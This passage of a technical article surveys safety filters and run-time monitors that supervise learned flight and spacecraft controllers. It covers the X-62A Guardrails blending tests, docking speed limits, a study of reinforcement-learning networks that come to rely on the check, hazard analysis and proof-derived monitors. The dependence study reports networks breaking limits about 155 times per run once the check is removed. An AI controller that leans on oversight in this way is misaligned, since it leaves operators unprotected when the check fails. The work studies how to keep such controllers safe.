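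The commands are a roll rate and a load factor, the force pressing the pilot into the seat as a multiple of normal weight. Suppose β = 1, the pilot commands 4 g, and the backup commands 1.2 g, the load factor of a level turn at a bank angle of about 34°. At m = 0.7, λ is exp(−0.7), or 0.497. The blended command is then 0.503 × 4 + 0.497 × 1.2, or about 2.6 g.

| Recovery margin m | Backup's share λ | Load factor commanded |
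|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 3.9 g |
| 2 | 14% | 3.6 g |
| 1 | 37% | 3.0 g |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.6 g |
| 0.3 | 74% | 1.9 g |
| 0 | 100% | 1.2 g |

A larger β delays the intervention and makes it steeper. With β = 3, the backup's share at m = 0.7 would be only 12%, and the aircraft would receive a command of about 3.7 g.

The aircraft cannot leave the safe set, because it would have to cross the boundary, where m = 0 and λ = 1. There, the command is exactly the backup's, whatever the pilot does with the stick, and the backup keeps the aircraft in the safe set from any state in it, including those on the boundary. This proof requires the blend to change continuously, which it does. If λ depended on h instead of m, the backup would get full control only when the aircraft was already at the fence, too late to turn.

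The blended command also stays within the load factor limits if the pilot's and the backup's commands do, because any weighted average of two values between 0.2 and 4 g is also in that range. The proof holds whatever the pilot intends, as long as the pilot's command varies smoothly enough with the aircraft's state. Ordinary neural networks meet this mild condition, so a learned controller could replace the pilot without a new proof.

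### Pushing against a limit

A pilot who keeps pushing against a limit reaches a balance with the backup. Suppose the aircraft is just below a ceiling with its wings level, the pilot pulls for 2 g, and the backup commands 0.5 g to ease the aircraft down. Level flight needs 1 g, and the blend gives 1 g when λ is about 0.67, which with β = 1 means a margin of 0.4. If the pilot pulls for 4 g, the balance moves to λ = 0.86 and a margin of 0.15. Pulling harder makes the aircraft settle closer to the ceiling, but it never goes through.

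If the backup commanded only 1 g, the only balance would be at λ = 1, where the pilot has no control. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem in an earlier version of the filter, described in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*. They designed the backup to move the drone a short distance away from the barrier, because stopping there would leave the pilot stuck. In one test, a pilot flew a drone at 104 km/h towards an invisible barrier and kept trying to get past it. The drone began to brake 15 m away and came no closer than 1.7 m.

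The filter for the drone ran on a 10-gram microcontroller in about a third of a millisecond. The main reason to prefer a blend to optimisation is that it needs so little computation. An optimising filter of this type also has to work out how a small change in each variable would alter the simulated path. For the eight-variable aircraft model, it must solve 72 equations in each cycle instead of 8.

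### The flight tests

The team flew 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft each time, often with instructions to try to break the limits.

The simplest test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and asked for far more than 4 g. For this limit, Guardrails cut off any command outside the range instead of using the blend. This assumed that the aircraft's response would approach a command gradually without overshooting it. The real response overshot, and the measured load factor exceeded the limit by fractions of a g.

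For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, climbed to the ceiling and kept trying to push through it, then did the same at the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. When the pilot lowered the nose at the ceiling, λ fell quickly to zero, so the filter did not resist movement away from the limit. λ never reached 1, so the pilot had some control throughout.

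In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to roll towards the fence, but this time λ was close to 1 and the aircraft hardly responded. The pilot therefore had very little control, although one aim of the altitude test had been to keep some pilot control at all times.

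The team then tested the limits together. In one test, the pilot descended towards a geofence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach the fence and the altitude floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60° while pulling it out of the descent. The pilot ended the test at about 140 seconds by disengaging the system. Because the pilot can do this, the limits are hard only while the system is engaged.

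Another test added the 4 g limit. The filter banked the aircraft to 75°, an angle at which level flight takes about 3.9 g, close to the limit. It returned control when the pilot turned away from the fence. The pilot then rolled to 75° the other way, turned hard back towards the fence and lowered the nose. Guardrails stopped this attempt too. At the floor, the pilot pulled hard to climb, and the filter allowed the climb but limited the command to 4 g. In the longest test, the pilot made repeated attempts over ten minutes, and the filter kept the aircraft inside the geofence and above the floor every time.

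The last two tests are also relevant to requested constraints. A 4 g cap widens turns and slows recoveries, so it shrinks the safe set, as gentler braking did for the cart carrying glassware. With the backup-set method, a designer can put the new cap into the simulated manoeuvre, and the recovery margin reflects it from the next cycle. This avoids recomputing the safe set, but the aircraft may already be outside the new set when the cap takes effect.

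### Overshoots, oscillation and early intervention

Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points were successful and that Guardrails satisfied the limits in every test. Strictly, this is incorrect, because measured load factors slightly exceeded the limit. The excess was probably harmless to a pilot used to much higher loads, but it is the clearest sign in the data of a gap between the model and the aircraft. The team suggest either setting the command limit a little below the true limit, or modelling the actuators in more detail and treating the load factor like the other limits.

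While the pilot was pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down for about 50 seconds. The blend itself caused this oscillation. When the backup raised the aircraft, the margin grew and λ fell, which gave the pilot's command more weight and sent the aircraft down again. The proof does not rule this out, because an aircraft that bounces inside the safe set is still safe.

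The team could have reduced the bouncing with a stronger backup manoeuvre, or with a blend that took away more of the pilot's control near the limit. They chose not to because they gave high priority to preserving the pilot's authority. That seems reasonable for a test aircraft with an expert on board. There is less reason to preserve a learned controller's authority near the limit, and a smoother ride might matter more.

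Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the floor. The exponential blend makes it hard to fix both this and the bouncing, because lowering β gives the backup more control near the limit but also makes the filter act from further out. A backup manoeuvre that pulled out of a descent before turning could help. It would need less height, because a turn diverts part of the wings' lift sideways.

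Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, propose a different way to choose λ. In each cycle, their filter uses the smallest backup share that stops the margin from shrinking faster than the barrier condition allows. A formula gives that share directly, so the aircraft does not need to run an optimisation program. They tested the rule only in simulation, on an aircraft flying at 200 m/s whose main controller kept commanding it to cross a geofence. With the exponential blend, λ switched back and forth between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rocked from side to side. With the new rule, it flew smoothly along the fence. The new rule requires solving 24 equations per cycle rather than 8, which is still far fewer than 72. It still applies a single weight to both commands, so the filter cannot correct the roll without also changing the load factor.

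### What the flights did not establish

The introduction to the Guardrails paper says the system supervises both human pilots and AI flight controllers, but a human flew every test the paper reports. The closest evidence on supervising a neural network comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes tests in which an optimising filter supervised a neural network on a detailed model of the X-62A. The researchers had not yet dealt formally with limits on the aircraft's commands, and named the backup-set method as a way to do so.

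The human pilots were a good substitute for a learned controller in one respect, because they deliberately tried to break the limits. But a pilot who feels the aircraft resisting may ease off or change tactics. If a network had been trained without the filter, the aircraft would no longer respond as it had in training, and the network might issue stronger commands or alternate rapidly between extreme ones. In theory, the filter would still keep the aircraft inside the safe set, but the flight could be much rougher than any of the September 2024 flights.

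Fourteen successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 19% at 95% confidence, even if the test points had been repeated trials of one task. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on the proof, which applies to a simplified model of the aircraft. The model treats the X-62A as a point mass, ignores wind, and does not predict changes in airspeed. It also sets the angle of attack to zero, so the modelled aircraft cannot stall.

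This last simplification matters because steep, high-g turns slow an aircraft down. The team saw speed drop rapidly in some tests and suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. Without them, the filter could steer an aircraft away from a fence and towards a stall, the outcome that the Airbus protection prevents. Singletary and colleagues point out that filters based on even simpler models have worked on drones and four-legged robots, and that existing theory gives practical assurances for the full machine. But those assurances depend on how closely the real aircraft follows the simplified model's commands, and the overshoots show that it did not follow them exactly.

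The proof also assumes that the software has the aircraft's true state, the assumption that failed on Qantas flight 72. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup-set method to cases where the software has only an estimate of the state, with some error.

### What a pilot can learn from a blend or a switch

The X-62A's existing safety system works by switching. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the service that the trips protect the aircraft very well but can be disconcerting, because at first "things still look like they're going bad".

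A blended intervention is much easier for the pilot to overlook than a trip. After a trip, the pilot knows that something has intervened and that they must now fly the aircraft, even if it is not obvious which of the 200 limits was responsible. One aim of the altitude test was to change the commands so gradually that the pilot would feel nothing abrupt. This makes the flight comfortable, but it also removes the jolt that would have alerted the pilot to the intervention. If the pilot asks for 4 g and the aircraft gives 2.6 g, the pilot may not be able to tell whether the filter has intervened, the aircraft has a fault, or it is flying too slowly to pull harder. The captain who landed on the Hudson had a similar problem when the flight computers weakened the effect of full back stick.

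A pilot who already understands a blend can learn more from it than from a switch, because the resistance grows as the margin shrinks. The Guardrails pilots understood the blend, knew the limits beforehand and were trying to hit them, so their flights are weak evidence of how a surprised pilot would react. When a learned controller is flying, the safety pilot loses this cue because they aren't moving the stick. They have no request to compare with the aircraft's response, and can't feel whether a turn came from the network or the filter.

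A display could show the pilot why the filter intervened, without much extra work. The software already computes λ, and the limit with the lowest value on the simulated path is the one that caused the intervention, so a message such as "geofence, 50% backup" would need no further analysis. The message would still be wrong if the position data were wrong, but the pilot would know what to check.

Another option is to warn the pilot and leave the controls alone. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, developed a monitor that gives test pilots a continuous risk number and an alert a quarter of a second before the aircraft is likely to break a limit. They simulated aircraft with slightly different handling and collected 50 flights in which a rudder manoeuvre pushed the sideways acceleration to 0.5 g. The monitor scores new flights by their similarity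 to those 50 and to safe ones. The team set the alert threshold using the 50 unsafe flights. To miss no more than 10% of dangerous flights, for instance, the monitor has to catch 46 of the 50.

In simulation, the miss rate stayed below the chosen bound. This guarantee is statistical and holds only if the real aircraft resembles the simulated ones. A quarter-second of warning also gives a person barely enough time to start reacting, so the warning is a weak replacement for an automatic limit. It might work better as an explanation alongside one.

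### Safety limits when AI flies the X-62A

Public accounts of AI flights on the X-62A describe switches and human takeovers rather than blends. When the Air Force and the US defence research agency DARPA first put learned controllers on the aircraft in late 2022, they left the safety trips unchanged. Gray credits the trips with keeping every such flight in the "low risk" category, no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Either the aircraft or the safety pilot can disconnect the experimental system, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots did not have to disconnect it during the 2023 dogfights against a crewed F-16.

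Human crews stayed on board as the tests became more ambitious. In autumn 2025, test pilot students flew about half a dozen flights in a project called Have Remy, in which AI agents dodged simulated missiles. The crew took over when an agent finished a run or exceeded a safety parameter, the magazine Aerospace America reports. On one flight, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats under negative g. With the 0.2 g lower limit from the Guardrails tests, the filter would have prevented the negative g, but the aircraft would also have missed the agent's intended path. An agent trained without such a limit may not recover well from that deviation.

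The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the students also gave feedback on monitoring software that compares how an agent behaves in flight with how it behaves in simulation. Such a monitor could show that an agent is outside the conditions it trained for, even when the aircraft is well within its limits.

The most recent tests come closer to what Guardrails does. In April 2026, the school tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler doesn't describe how the rules work or how often they intervened. In a parallel programme that month, AI agents used a live infrared sensor to intercept another jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*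 (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that the test flights still carry a human safety pilot.

Pilots have also asked for limits. Shield AI, one of the companies behind the dogfighting agents, describes an example in *Autonomy for the World*. The agents had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, but in early flights pilots found that the agents closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. The pilots proposed a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target, much like the cart's stopping-distance limit. Engineers built the rule into the agents' training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. However, the rule is a soft limit because it acts only through training.

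## Neural-network spacecraft docking under a speed limit that tightens with distance

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and their partners have studied a rule for spacecraft docking that resembles the pilots' closing-speed rule for the X-62A agents, but they enforce it during the approach. Docking requires one spacecraft to touch another gently. In 2005, a pre-programmed spacecraft called DART suffered a series of faults during an automatic rendezvous and collided with its target (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, 2025).

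### The docking task

An active spacecraft, the deputy, approaches a passive one, the chief. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021), the deputy has a mass of 12 kg and can push with up to 1 newton along each of three axes. This limits its acceleration to 0.083 m/s² along each axis, so it needs 24 seconds to stop from 2 m/s.

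The model describes where the deputy is relative to the chief. The x axis points away from the Earth, y points in the direction of travel, and z is perpendicular to both. The deputy then moves according to the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations:

x acceleration = 3n²x + 2n × (y velocity) + Fx/m

y acceleration = −2n × (x velocity) + Fy/m

z acceleration = −n²z + Fz/m

Here F is the thrust, m is the deputy's mass, and n is the angle the chief sweeps around the Earth each second. Its value is 0.001027 radians, or one orbit every 102 minutes. The terms containing n come from the orbital motion. For example, a deputy 1 km farther from the Earth than the chief accelerates outward at about 0.003 m/s². The equations treat both craft as points and hold only when the craft are close together and the chief's orbit is circular.

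The deputy can circle the chief once per orbit on certain ellipses without using thrust, for as long as the model holds. They serve as parking orbits, and the backup controller steers towards one of them.

The task has become a common test case. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses a 12 kg deputy and the same value of n to test methods for analysing neural network controllers.

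### The speed limit

The limit is a straight line:

permitted speed = 0.2 m/s + 4n × distance to the chief

The deputy may travel at up to 4.31 m/s at 1 km and 0.61 m/s at 100 m. The constant 0.2 m/s is its maximum docking speed. A separate cap of 10 m/s applies along each axis.

If the deputy flew straight in from 1 km at the speed limit, it would arrive in about 12 minutes. At a fixed 0.2 m/s, the same trip would take 83 minutes.

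The slope is a multiple of n because of the parking orbits. At the closest point of an ellipse in the orbital plane, the deputy moves at 2n times its distance from the chief, e.g. 0.2 m/s at 100 m. A slope of 2n would just accommodate these ellipses, but a deputy parked on a tilted one could exceed the speed limit. A slope of 4n allows for the tilted ellipses too.

Dunlap and colleagues argue that the thrusters are always strong enough to keep the deputy within the speed limit. If so, every state within the limits is also in the safe set, which is rarely true of physical machines. At 1 km, a deputy flying straight in at the permitted speed must brake at about 0.018 m/s², roughly a fifth of what its thrusters can provide.

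However, their published condition mistakenly compares a thrust in newtons with a required acceleration, without dividing by the deputy's mass. With the mass included, the condition fails at 10 km, the largest distance considered, because it requires 0.29 m/s² and the thrusters provide 0.083. The conclusion still seems right, because the condition allows for a speed of 41 m/s at that distance, which the 10 m/s cap rules out. With the cap, a deputy approaching along one axis never has to brake at more than about 0.05 m/s².

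### Four designs compared

Dunlap and colleagues classify run time assurance by how it monitors the system and how it intervenes. Explicit monitoring uses a formula for the safe set that engineers work out in advance. In implicit monitoring, the software simulates the backup controller during flight. Run time assurance can intervene by switching to a different command or by using optimisation to find the acceptable command closest to the proposed one.

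| Design | Before flight | In each control cycle | Change to the command | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Engineers derive the formula for the safe set | Predict the next state and test it against the formula | Replaced by one that holds the deputy at the limit | 1 |
| Explicit optimisation | Engineers derive the formula and, from it, bounds on how fast the margin may shrink | Solve a small optimisation problem | Adjusted as little as possible | 3.25 |
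| Implicit switching | Engineers design a backup controller and choose safe parking orbits | Simulate the backup's path | Replaced by the backup's command | 11.3 |
| Implicit optimisation | Same as for implicit switching | Simulate the path, work out how it would change with the state, and solve an optimisation problem | Adjusted as little as possible | 13.3 |

In this study, a conventional controller under supervision drove the deputy aggressively towards the chief without accounting for the limits. The deputy started 9.85 km away. All four designs kept it within the limits. With explicit switching, the deputy travelled along the limit. With either form of optimisation, intervention began earlier and the deputy never quite reached the limit. Implicit switching chattered, flipping rapidly between the main controller and the backup.

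Another drawback of switching is that the designers had to rank the limits in case the deputy was about to break several at once. They gave the distance-based speed limit priority over the 10 m/s caps. Optimisation looks for one command that satisfies every limit, so Dunlap and colleagues recommend it for real operations if the computer is fast enough. They also recommend explicit monitoring wherever a formula exists.

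The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, but the task suits the explicit designs unusually well because its safe set has a simple formula. The implicit designs simulated only five seconds ahead, which is too short to reach a distant parking orbit. This did no harm here because the deputy could always slow down in time. For a machine that can enter states it cannot recover from, the implicit designs would have to simulate further ahead, which would make them even slower.

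When nobody can write down a formula for the safe set, a neural network can learn it instead. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) applies this approach to a docking model with 13 variables, including the craft's orientation and rotation. In simulation, the craft docked 98.9% of the time and collided less than 1% of the time. Each control step took 16 milliseconds, whereas a controller that solved a full optimisation problem took more than 12 seconds per step and docked 83% of the time. However, the safety check then depends on a learned component, and a collision rate measured in simulation is weaker evidence than a proof.

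All four designs return control as soon as the danger passes. Dunlap and colleagues place them in the middle of a sequence of fallbacks. If the check isn't enough, or an operator wants to pause and investigate odd behaviour, a latched backup can take the deputy to a parking orbit and keep it there. The last resort is "sun safe mode", in which the craft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth.

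### Does a network come to rely on the check?

Neural networks for docking usually learn by reinforcement learning. The network tries commands in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results, and training gradually adjusts it to increase that reward. Engineers can leave the check on during training to keep the deputy within its limits, but the network may then never learn to slow down by itself.

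Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 networks to find out. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. The team used a pendulum and two versions of the docking task, trained ten networks in each configuration, and tested every trained network 100 times with the check on and 100 times with it off.

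The deputy started at rest, 100 to 150 m from the chief. To dock, it had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit's slope was 2n, half the 2021 value. These are the results for docking in two dimensions with explicit switching and a widely used training algorithm called PPO:

| How the network trained | Docked, check on | Docked, check off | Average violations per run, check off |
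|---|---|---|---|
| No check, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No check, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Check on, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Check on, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Check on, network taught the corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Hamilton and colleagues judge a network's dependence on the check by whether its reward and docking rate fall when they remove it. With implicit switching, both fell sharply. Networks trained with the check and no penalty docked 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%, so penalties didn't always eliminate the dependence. Dependence also varied between networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

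However, the docking rate can hide a network's dependence on the check, because a network can learn to reach the chief without learning to keep to the speed limit. In the table, networks trained with the check and no penalty still docked 83% of the time without it, but they broke a limit about 155 times per run, and runs averaged 230 steps.

Training the network on the corrected commands worked worst. When the check was on, it intervened at almost every step. The team suggest that the interventions kept the network from exploring enough to find something better.

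They conclude that penalties matter more than using the check during training. Across all their experiments, the most consistent method was to train without the check and penalise violations. If training has to be safe, e.g. on real hardware, they recommend keeping the check on and penalising interventions. They also found that explicit switching was the best check design for training, probably because it intervenes late and exposes the network to more varied situations.

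Networks trained with a second algorithm, SAC, docked in at most 6% of two-dimensional runs with explicit switching. However, the team notes that the rewards were chosen with PPO in mind, so the docking results are weak evidence of which algorithm works better with a check.

The speed limit also doesn't quite match the definition of success. At 20 m, the limit allows 0.24 m/s, a speed that counts as a crash, so a deputy could obey the limit and still fail. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) avoids this by measuring distance from the edge of the docking region, where the limit is then exactly 0.2 m/s.

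Dependence on the check may not always be bad. The safety proof doesn't rely on the network. With the check on, the unpenalised networks also finished their runs in about half as many steps as the penalised ones (349 against 710), because they pushed against the speed limit throughout the approach. *Learning When to Act* (2026) treats the check as useful for a network to exploit. Its networks choose each command and how long to wait before the next one. In simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor, networks trained with the check needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer commands per run than those trained without it.

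The argument against letting the network depend on the check is that the check might fail, or someone might turn it off. A network that has learned to keep to the limits then provides a second layer of protection, which seems worth a slower approach when nobody can reach the craft to repair it.

A check also can't make a network dock, since a deputy that stays in a parking orbit forever breaks no limit. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) therefore aims to verify directly that a docking network reaches the chief and keeps to the speed limit. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the researchers proved that the deputy would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region and would never crash. The proof covered two-dimensional docking, and the method is currently limited to small networks and simple motion.

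### Hazards that the check removes, leaves or adds

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, looked for what could go wrong across the whole system in a hypothetical flight test, where a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. An optimising check, of the kind tried for docking, keeps the aircraft apart and inside a geofence. The neural-network aircraft also has a safety pilot on board and safety trips like the X-62A's.

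Their method examines every signal between the parts of the system. For each one, the analysts ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early, too late or too long. They started from six hazards:

1. The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground.
2. It goes out of control.
3. It leaves the permitted airspace.
4. It manoeuvres so hard that it harms the pilot or the structure.
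5. It fails to keep its test data.
6. It doesn't carry out the planned test.

If the check works, the network can't make the aircraft collide with the lead aircraft or leave the airspace. Most other hazards remain. For instance, the check doesn't account for the turbulent jet wash behind the lead aircraft, which can cause a loss of control. The network learns in training to stay out of the wash, but only as a soft limit, and the analysis requires the safety pilot to know that the check doesn't enforce it.

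The check also adds new ways for the first four hazards to arise, because it can send a dangerous command itself:

| What could go wrong | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| The check receives a false position for either aircraft | Compare readings with recent ones and with what the aircraft can do; alert the pilot if they are implausible |
| It computes its answer too late | Synchronise the clocks, and allow only part of each cycle for the computation |
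| It sends a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots | Make both components use the same units and format |
| Someone enters the wrong geofence or separation distance | Display the units clearly and test the values for plausibility |
| Someone turns the check on when the aircraft is already outside a limit | Warn them before they turn it on |
| The check steers the aircraft into jet wash | The safety pilot watches for this |

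The false position is the type of failure that injured passengers on Qantas flight 72. An unnecessary intervention can also spoil the test (hazard 6), so the analysis requires the check to act only when it has to. Engineers would still need to choose acceptable rates of false alarms and missed dangers.

The analysis also led the team to decide that the cockpit interface should test any new geofence before sending it to the check, and tell the pilot at once if the fence isn't feasible. The crew would need to change the geofence in flight as conditions on the test range changed, and a new fence might be too close for the aircraft to avoid. The team assumed that the pilot would be flying when the change took effect.

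This was an exercise on paper, so it shows how failures could happen but not how often. The authors describe the requirements as early research. Many of the safeguards ultimately rely on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window to check the instruments. A satellite has no one on board to do this, and its operator on the ground depends on data from the satellite.

### Supervising several satellites

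AFRL's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme combined neural networks, run time assurance and an operator interface for satellites that fly close to one another. Its example mission was inspection, in which one or more satellites, called deputies, fly around another, called the chief, and view its surface.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a check that enforces 14 constraints at once. They list 11 kinds, some of which presumably count more than once because they apply along several axes:

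| Area | Limits |
|---|---|
| Motion | Avoid collisions; slow down near the chief; don't stray too far from it; stay below a maximum speed on each axis; stay on a path that would not lead to a collision if the thrusters failed |
| Pointing | Keep sensitive sensors away from the Sun; keep the orientation needed to communicate with the ground; don't rotate too fast |
| Resources | Keep components at an acceptable temperature; generate enough power; stay within a fuel budget |

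An optimising filter enforces most of these limits together. Some limits, such as the fuel budget, don't fit the filter's mathematical form, so the check handles them by switching.

A neural network on each satellite proposes commands, and a person on the ground supervises. The interface is meant to show the satellite's state, the command the network proposed and what the check allowed. In a settings window, the operator can turn limits on or off, change their values, and drag them up or down to set their priority. Help cards explain each limit with a diagram. A timeline shows when the check intervened and why, e.g. to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. The crew of Qantas flight 72 had no such record. Satellite operators may also have more time to read it than they did, because even the last kilometre of an approach can take several minutes.

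Operators can compare the predicted paths of several networks, some trained to save fuel and others to save time, and pick one or enter a plan by hand. The team had hoped to let operators adjust a network's priorities during a mission, but the method wasn't mature enough. Operators can therefore control the check in much more detail than they can the network. If the network's behaviour is still unacceptable, they can override it with scripted commands.

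Changes to the limits take effect in real time, so requested constraints are easy to add, but adding them isn't necessarily safe. If an operator halves the slope of the docking speed limit from 4n to 2n while a deputy is 1 km from the chief and approaching at the permitted 4.31 m/s, the limit drops to 2.25 m/s, and the deputy would need about 27 seconds of full braking to get below it. Hobbs and colleagues don't mention a test of new values like the one proposed for the geofence, though the software that enforces the limits could probably run one.

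The team tested the combined system on small drones that fly like satellites. In this experiment, described in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), the network and the check used the measured positions of real drones instead of simulated data. The drones stayed on task and within their limits despite disturbances. On another ground platform, at Georgia Tech, people with a joystick stood in for the unverified controller while a check kept a simulated sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone. Abate, Mote and colleagues had designed that check to work even when outside forces disturb the spacecraft (*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, 2022).

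The software also ran fast enough on processors that tolerate some radiation. The networks and most versions of the check took at most 2 milliseconds, and the inspection task needs no more than ten commands a second. The check ran faster when the network's commands were already safe, which is another reason to penalise interventions in training. Hobbs and colleagues report no timings for fully radiation-hardened processors, which are often a decade or more behind ordinary ones.

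There is much less evidence about the interface. The screens in the 2025 paper are mock-ups, developed in consultation with members of the US Space Force. Hobbs and colleagues left analysis of the interface's effectiveness to future work, including whether it helps operators understand the system and trust it to the right degree. They planned a study with experienced spacecraft operators but do not appear to have published the results.

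## Monitors derived from proofs, and how to switch limits safely between modes

The speed limit for docking came with a proof, but the published condition left out the deputy's mass. Such errors are easy to miss in a long derivation, and a monitor built on a faulty derivation enforces the wrong limit. One remedy is to have a computer check every step of the proof and then generate the monitor from the checked proof.

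### A safety theorem for a car

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. It suits machines in which software decisions alternate with continuous motion. Platzer (2019) reports in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that researchers have used it to verify designs for ground robots, railways and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

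A safety theorem in KeYmaera X states that every possible run of a model of the machine meets a safety condition if it starts in a state that meets a starting condition. The model usually lists the commands the controller may choose in each state, but not which one it will choose. One proof therefore covers any controller that keeps to the list, including a neural network.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that must not pass a stop sign. The car is d metres from the sign and travels at speed v. It can brake at rate b and accelerate at rate A, and it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds.

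- Starting condition: v² ≤ 2bd, so the car can still stop in time.
- Braking: always allowed.
- Accelerating: allowed only if 2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).
- Safety condition: the car never passes the sign.

Like the cart's monitor, the rule for accelerating is based on the state one cycle ahead. After accelerating for ε seconds, the car is moving at v + Aε and has travelled vε + Aε²/2 metres. The formula requires that the car can still stop in the distance that remains. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s², accelerates at 3 m/s² and decides ten times a second. It needs 33.3 m to stop, and it may accelerate only if it has at least 36.4 m left.

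The proof shows that v² ≤ 2bd remains true after every permitted choice, so it holds for any number of cycles. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch contrasts this with tools that compute everywhere a network-controlled machine could go. Those tools have to overestimate the range of possible motion, so in practice their guarantees cover only a few seconds, while a flight may last hours.

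Stating a theorem this precisely also exposes hidden assumptions. In Platzer's version, the seemingly obvious claim that a dropped ball never rises above its starting height becomes a theorem only once the model states that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and that a bounce adds no speed.

A prover cannot check whether the model matches the world. Fulton and colleagues point out that such proofs assume the software has the positions of the relevant objects, that the model includes everything other road users might do, and that the equations predict motion accurately enough. To get the distance d, a real car has to find the stop sign in a camera image.

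### From the proof to a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses the gap between the model and the real machine by turning the proved model into tests that software can run during operation. Its main example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the level x and chooses a net inflow f at least once every ε seconds. The model allows any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, because an inflow within that limit cannot overfill the tank before the next decision.

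ModelPlex can derive three monitors from a model like this:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command goes out | Whether the proved model allows this command in the present state |
| Model monitor | At the start of the next cycle | Whether the model can explain the change that the sensors measured |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command goes out | Whether the machine would stay safe for the next cycle despite disturbances up to a stated size |

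In a simulation with decisions every two seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow at 4 seconds. The controller monitor rejected the command, and a fail-safe action drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, Mitsch and Platzer added a small inflow that the model did not include. The controller monitor did not trigger because the commands were acceptable, but at 14 seconds the model monitor detected that the level had risen more than the commanded flow could have caused.

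A model monitor detects a departure from the model only after it has happened. In the simulation, the extra inflow was small enough for the fail-safe action to compensate. If the real machine could depart from the model by any amount between two measurements, no monitor could guarantee safety, so designers have to quantify the largest disturbance they expect.

They can also build known errors into the model, as with the cart's worn brakes. Suppose the measured level is half a litre below the maximum and the controller runs every 2 seconds, so the basic limit is 0.25 litres per second. If the sensor may be wrong by 0.05 litres, the valves may deliver 10% too much and the clock may run 1% slow, the limit falls to about 0.20 litres per second.

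KeYmaera X generated the controller monitors automatically and proved each one correct. This took about 3 seconds for a cruise-control model and about 23 seconds for a robot that avoids obstacles. The cruise-control monitor is a formula with 78 arithmetic and logical operations, which a small processor can evaluate in every cycle. Model monitors were harder to generate. For cruise control, an older version of the prover needed human guidance and produced a formula with 1,111 operations.

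### Restricting what a learner may try

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), used ModelPlex monitors to restrict a controller while it was still learning. In every cycle, the software does the following:

1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the present state.
2. If the model explains the change, the learner chooses from the actions that the controller monitor allows.
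3. If the model doesn't explain it, the learner may choose any action at all.

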